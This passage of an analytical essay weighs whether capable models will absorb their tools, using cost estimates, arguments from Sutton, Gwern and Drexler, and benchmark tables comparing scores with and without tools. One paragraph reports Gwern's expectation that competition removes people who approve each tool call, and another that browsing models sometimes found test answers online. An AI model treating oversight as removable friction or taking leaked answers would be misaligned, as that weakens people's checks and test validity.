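Another option is to answer from the weights in ordinary cases but always call the tool when the stakes are high. If a call raises accuracy by 1 percentage point and the record of it has no value, a $0.002 call pays for itself once a right answer is worth more than $0.20. If a tenth of the questions are worth more than that, calling the tool only for those cuts fees by 90%. The software has to recognize those questions, preferably by a definite criterion such as the amount of money involved. The model also has to remain able to use the tool well, which it won't if training lets its calls fall almost to zero, as they did for one policy in *PRIOR*.

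Training the model to work both with and without the tool takes the most work. Zhou and colleagues did this with their spatial tools, but they needed two versions of every training example. Each release also needs testing with the tool, without it, and preferably with a faulty version of it. The Countdown policy that always had a calculator collapsed without it, and testing only with the calculator would have hidden this.

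### Short sums, current prices and proofs

A model usually doesn't need a calculator for short arithmetic. GPT-5.5 gets 99% of products of short numbers right, so a calculator can add at most $0.001 per answer at the invented value of a correct answer. A calculator is worth keeping if the arithmetic is a step in a long calculation, where one mistake can spoil the whole result, or if it determines an invoice or a dose and someone may later ask for the working. If the calculator is down, the model can do the arithmetic itself and say that it did.

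Current prices are worth keeping outside the model. Suppose a model has memorized every price in a catalog, 2% of the prices change each month, and a right answer is worth ten cents. After two months about 4% of its answers are wrong, so a lookup is worth $0.004 on average, more than the $0.0025 OpenAI charges to search a customer's own files, excluding tokens. A web search at $0.02 would take about a year to become worthwhile, but quoting a customer the wrong price could easily cost more than ten cents, which would make the search worthwhile sooner. Prices can also expire quickly. OpenAI, for example, guaranteed one promotional price on its own list only until November 21, 2026. If the lookup fails, the model should report the price as unavailable or give the old one with its date.

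Most of the value of proof checking is in the record, so the verdict has to come from the kernel. A model that predicts the verdict can still save money. Suppose a kernel run costs $0.50 and one draft in 100 is correct, so finding a valid proof costs $50 on average. A predictor that discards 90% of the bad drafts and 5% of the good ones would reduce this to about $5.70, not counting the cost of writing extra drafts to replace the good ones it discards. Every accepted proof would still have passed the kernel.

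## Must more capable systems lose the boundary between model and tool?

More capable systems don't have to lose the boundary between model and tool. Models will probably absorb some functions, such as reading charts, as they improve. But the best-known arguments that the boundary will fade are mostly about systems learning to use outside resources well, which they can do while all of those resources remain outside the model.

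### Location, portability and access

The boundary between model and tool can mean three separate things. The first is location, or whether outside software or the model's own weights do the computation. Absorption moves the computation into the weights. The second is portability, or whether the model's skill survives when someone swaps the tool for another that does the same job. The third is access, or whether people can inspect the tool, test it on its own and replace it.

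One of these can weaken while the others remain. A commercial search engine runs outside the model, and the model can switch to a rival engine, but customers can't inspect how either engine ranks pages. In ZeroSearch, a language model stood in for the search engine during training. This model was separate from the policy, and the researchers could swap it for Google, but its workings were as hard to inspect as the policy's.

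TInR left every tool outside the model but tied the model's skill to one catalog of tools, because new tools required more training. Tool-to-Self moved chart reading into the model's weights and left the chart program intact, so anyone who keeps the program can run it and the model on the same chart and compare the results.

Access is also less useful without portability. A company can replace a faulty calculator only if its model can use the new one. If the model has learned the old calculator's quirks, the company may have to retrain the model.

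### The case that the boundary will fade

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The two general methods are learning and searching through many possibilities. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go programs succeeded twenty years later with search and self-play, and statistical methods beat hand-built ones in speech recognition. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first and then held back progress.

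The conclusion that separate tools will disappear needs two more premises: that a tool is a piece of built-in human knowledge, and that a network with enough computation will do the tool's job better. Both are plausible for specialist vision programs. Computer vision once used hand-designed edge detection, and Sutton notes that modern networks no longer use it. Tool-to-Self looks like a further step in that direction.

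The second premise fails for a calculator, because a network can't be more accurate than exact arithmetic and has to do far more computation to match it. It also fails for a search engine whenever the engine helps by supplying information the network doesn't have.

The chess example even favors some tools. The winning program ran its search as ordinary code on special hardware, while the approach built on human understanding of chess lost. A policy that writes a short program to test 10,000 cases is likewise using a code interpreter as a general way to apply computation. The lesson counts more clearly against hand-written rules for when to call a tool. ReTool fits this well, since its model performed far better after learning from outcomes than after imitating constructed examples.

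People also decide which tools exist. A crop-and-zoom tool, for example, reflects a person's idea of how to examine an image, and a network might find a better way. This is a good reason to expect learned tools to replace hand-designed ones, but it doesn't settle whether they should run inside the model, because a learned chart reader can be a separate program too.

The writer Gwern uses "tool" differently in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only provides information and leaves every action to people, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will be more useful and more intelligent. A system that learns to choose actions can learn which parts of its input deserve attention, how long to keep computing, which data to learn from, and how to use outside software and databases.

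According to the essay, there is also no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and a system can do more if it can model and control more of them. When Google Maps lists routes, for example, drivers follow them and so change the traffic it is describing. On this view, a calculator is one more layer for a policy to control. This is a claim about learning to use the calculator, which a policy can do perfectly without being able to multiply.

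The boundary between model and tool does blur in one family of designs that Gwern discusses. Neural Turing machines and their relatives are networks with an attached memory, and in some of them the training gradient passes through the memory's read and write operations, so training can adjust the whole system at once. When a model uses an ordinary calculator or search engine, the policy gradient trains only what the model writes.

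Gwern gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tool AIs. An agent can always choose to just answer, so it can match a tool AI where actions don't help and beat it where they do. The same reasoning applies to a model with a calculator, which can always decline to call it. The essay acknowledges that the proof assumes the system has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Current models often haven't learned this. GPT-5.2, for example, lost about 4 points on grade-school problems when Zeng and colleagues offered it a Python interpreter. The proof is about the best possible policy, which training may not find. It also supports giving the model a tool rather than having the model absorb one.

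The economic half of the essay relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step can't save more time than the step takes. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, then removing the person can at most double its speed. The law also limits the gain from absorption. If tools take up a fraction $f$ of the time spent on a task, then absorbing all of them at no cost would speed up the task by a factor of

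$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

In the measurements of agent systems described earlier, tools took 13% to 48% of task time, so eliminating that time would speed up tasks by a factor of 1.15 to 1.92. The real gain would be smaller, because the model would have to do the tools' work itself.

The demand for speed puts more pressure on people's ability to check tool calls than on the separation between model and tool. A person who approves every call slows the system down even if the tool is fast, and Gwern expects competition to push such people out. That could happen even if every tool stayed separate from the model. People would then have to rely on checks that don't make the system wait, such as reading the call records afterwards.

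### The case that the boundary can remain

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which general capability comes from many separate AI services, including services that develop new services, so no single system has to contain every skill. It also predicts that, under the right pressures, a system that trains with access to an efficient resource will not develop the same capability itself. To use the capability, the system will then have to use a resource that people can identify. If this is right, developers can influence what a network learns to do itself by choosing which external resources to supply.

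The pressures Drexler means are limits on model size, training time and the compute needed to run the model, which make it wasteful for a model to learn a skill its tool already has. Evidence supports the prediction where such limits apply. When Houliston and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with a database, the networks learned to query it once there were too many facts to memorize easily.

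It fits large pretrained models less well. These learn much of their arithmetic before they use a calculator, and a reward based only on outcomes doesn't push them to lose it. The crop-and-zoom models of Ma and colleagues trained with an efficient tool throughout, but their accuracy without the tool rose about as much as that of models trained without it.

Drexler accepts that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes whose functions people can't separate and test, but argues that a general system has many different jobs, and no single combination of inputs, outputs and objective will train all of them well. A system that learns to drive using only data from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, although children often do so on playgrounds. A separate model of human behavior could learn from both places, and developers could test it in depth and reuse it elsewhere.

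Large language models are the most serious objection to this, since one set of weights can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. In a follow-up four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler admits that he had expected specialized systems to provide such services. He grants that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" weaken the argument about the complexity of putting broad functions into one system. He adds that toolchains and mixtures of different models were also spreading, as the services model would predict.

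Both observations are correct, but they concern different functions. Nobody had an exact program for translation or summarization, which merged into one model. Exact programs do exist for arithmetic, database lookup and proof checking, and developers still connect models to them as external tools. So whether a function stays outside the model may depend less on how capable the model is than on whether an exact or up-to-date version of the function exists elsewhere.

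In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, instead proposed a "cognitive core" of a few billion weights that gives up encyclopedic knowledge in favor of capability and runs all the time on a personal computer, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that a billion weights could be enough. Such a model would detect when it lacks a fact and look it up.

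Karpathy argues that most of the internet text used for training is of very poor quality, so a model needs a huge number of weights to compress it, and most of those weights are used for memorization. Larger models could help select better data and then train a small model on it. Karpathy also thinks that memorized documents interfere with a model's use of general methods of thought.

Patel was surprised that the core would need as many as a billion weights, given how fast small models were improving. Karpathy answered that the core should keep some knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up can't think in its head. A billion weights leave room for that. At the earlier estimates of 2 bits per weight and 7.8 bits per fact, they could hold at most about 256 million simple facts, or about 26 million if only a tenth of the capacity went to facts.

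The obvious objection is that larger models have been better at nearly everything. Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that they also stay coherent for longer when working in a loop with tools. Knowledge and thinking may be hard to separate, since search agents begin more than half of their queries from what they already know or suspect. The best models are also still large. Moonshot AI's July 2026 model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, although it uses only 104 billion of them for any one token.

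Karpathy could reply that these models are large because of the facts they store. Li's measurements are consistent with that, since reasoning at a given model size has improved quickly while recall of obscure facts has hardly improved. Karpathy was also talking about the next 10 to 20 years, so a large model in 2026 doesn't refute the forecast.

Model size only partly determines which work the model does itself and which it leaves to tools. If Karpathy is right, small models will depend heavily on lookup. If not, large models will answer more questions from memory but still need tools for new information and long exact computations.

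### What laboratories say about training with tools

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. Their system card describes them using tools inside their chains of thought, for example to crop an image, search the web or analyze data with Python.

OpenAI calls this "thinking with images" in its announcement of the models. The model and the tool remain separate, because a call to Python still runs Python even when it is interleaved with the reasoning. Developers can also connect the models to their own tools. Many of those tools can't have been part of the training, so the product relies on the models' skill carrying over to tools they weren't trained with.

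Moonshot AI trained K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the context. Developers must therefore send back the model's complete earlier messages at every turn, including the reasoning and tool calls. If their software drops the old reasoning, K3 may do worse even when every tool works. K3 thus depends on how the surrounding software handles the message history, which limits its portability in a way that testing the tools alone would not reveal.

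Reinforcement learning with tools teaches a model to operate them. The model could absorb some of what the tools do as a side effect, and the obvious way to check is to compare its scores with and without tools.

### Tool gaps from 2025 to late 2026

Humanity's Last Exam offers the longest comparison, because developers often report scores both with and without tools. The last column of the table divides the tool gap by the share of questions the model gets wrong without tools. If using tools never turned a right answer into a wrong one, this ratio would be the share of those questions that the model gets right with tools.

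| Model | Tool-free (%) | Tool-available (%) | Tool gap (points) | Gap as a share of tool-free errors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.3 | 44.9 | 22.6 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 26.5 | 41.7 | 15.2 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 58.0 | 13.5 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 | 21 |
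| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 13.7 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30 |

*Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models* gives the scores for Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5, both from 2025. DeepSeek reported its own scores, which are collected in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. The other scores come from Moonshot AI.

The gap shrank between the 2025 models and their 2026 successors, by 10 points for Kimi and by 2 to 4 for GPT. Within 2026 it mostly grew, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, and DeepSeek's stronger model has a larger gap than its weaker one. If more capable models were steadily absorbing their tools, the gap should have kept shrinking.

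Even the 10-point fall in the gap from Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3 is poor evidence of absorption, because better general ability would also reduce the gap. Suppose tools always correct a quarter of the answers a model gets wrong without them. A model that gets 20% right without tools has a gap of 20 points, and one that gets 60% right has a gap of 10. If tools had corrected the same share of errors for K3 as for K2 Thinking, K3's gap would have been about 16 points. So roughly 6 of the 10 points come from K3 making fewer mistakes without tools.

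The other 4 points could come from absorption, but they could also come from the remaining questions being harder or from a difference in testing. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the research firm Artificial Analysis measured the tool-free score, while Moonshot reported the score with tools. The raw gap can also be misleading. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 15.2 to 13.5 points but rose from 21% to 24% as a share of the remaining errors.

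"With tools" also means different things in different tests. LLM Reference lists one score that Meta obtained with a command line and a browser that couldn't open four named websites, while DeepSeek didn't specify its tools. OpenAI found that a model with browsing can sometimes find the exact answer to a test question online. It blocked the sites where this had happened, had another model review every attempt, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong. A tester who didn't take these precautions would report a larger gap for the same model.

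The highest score on that list, 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, is 14 points above K3's score with tools three months earlier. The list has no tool-free score for K3.1 Pro, so we can't tell whether the gain came more from its tools or from what it can do unaided.

### When the benchmark runs out of room

A tool gap can also close because the benchmark has become too easy. In April 2025, o4-mini with Python scored 99.5% on AIME 2025. Later models can beat that score by at most half a point, so any large improvement in accuracy without tools must shrink the gap.

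The same thing has happened on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. The next table compares MathVision with two other sets of visual questions, using the scores Moonshot AI reports with and without Python. CharXiv contains questions about charts from scientific papers. ZeroBench is a small set of very hard visual puzzles, each counted as solved if any of five attempts is right.

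| Model | MathVision, without → with (%) | CharXiv, without → with (%) | ZeroBench, without → with (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7 → 97.1 | 80.5 → 89.9 | 17 → 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2 → 96.8 | 84.1 → 89.0 | 22 → 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.3 → 97.8 | 84.8 → 91.3 | 23 → 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.8 → 98.6 | 88.9 → 93.5 | 23 → 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.8 → 97.8 | 84.6 → 89.1 | 17 → 35 |

On MathVision, the tool-free scores differ by as much as 9 points, but all five scores with Python fall between 96.8% and 98.6%. The gap between a model's two scores therefore depends mostly on its tool-free score, and the models that do best without tools have small gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is only 2 points, but this doesn't show that it hardly needs Python, because Python doubles its score on ZeroBench.

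From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, the gap between scores with and without Python fell from 10.4 to 3.8 points on MathVision and rose from 17 to 23 on ZeroBench. ZeroBench has so few puzzles that the rise could be chance, but its results are no evidence that the newer model benefits less from Python. As models improve, tools make a difference only on harder questions, and a fixed benchmark eventually has no questions that are hard enough.

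These comparisons show that the strongest models of 2026 still gain a lot from tools when the questions are hard enough. They can't show whether training with tools made the models absorb what the tools do, because no laboratory has published an otherwise identical model trained without tools.

### What happens when someone swaps the tool

Replacement tests measure portability directly. Coding agents allow a partial replacement test, because the same model can run in different harnesses. A harness is the software that describes the tools to the model, runs its calls and manages its context. Moonshot AI recommends its own harness, Kimi Code, as the best one for K3, but the scores it published for K3 differ little between harnesses.

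| Benchmark | K3 with Kimi Code (%) | K3 with another harness (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 67.3 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 | 73.7 (Claude Code) |

The second benchmark has 80 tasks, so a difference of 0.8 points is less than one task. This is good evidence that K3's coding skill isn't tied to one company's software. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tools, because the harnesses all let a model edit files and run commands, and Moonshot may have trained K3 with several of them.

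Search is a harder test because the researchers changed what the tool returned. In ZeroSearch, training with the largest simulated search engine prepared a policy for Google about as well as training with Google itself. Three of the four SSRL models also improved when real search results replaced the ones they had generated themselves, but the larger Llama model got worse. So skill with one source of documents usually carried over to another, but a developer couldn't have assumed that it would for a particular model.

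Renaming is the mildest change, but it still worsens some models' performance. In the test by Lv and colleagues, it affected the imitation-trained agent more than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that learning from outcomes can help a skill transfer better, although the comparison covers only two agents.

A stricter version would swap the names of two tools, so that "add" subtracts and "subtract" adds, and describe both correctly. A model that reads the descriptions would still get the right answers, but one that had memorized what each name used to do would call the wrong tool, even though both tools worked correctly and could be inspected.
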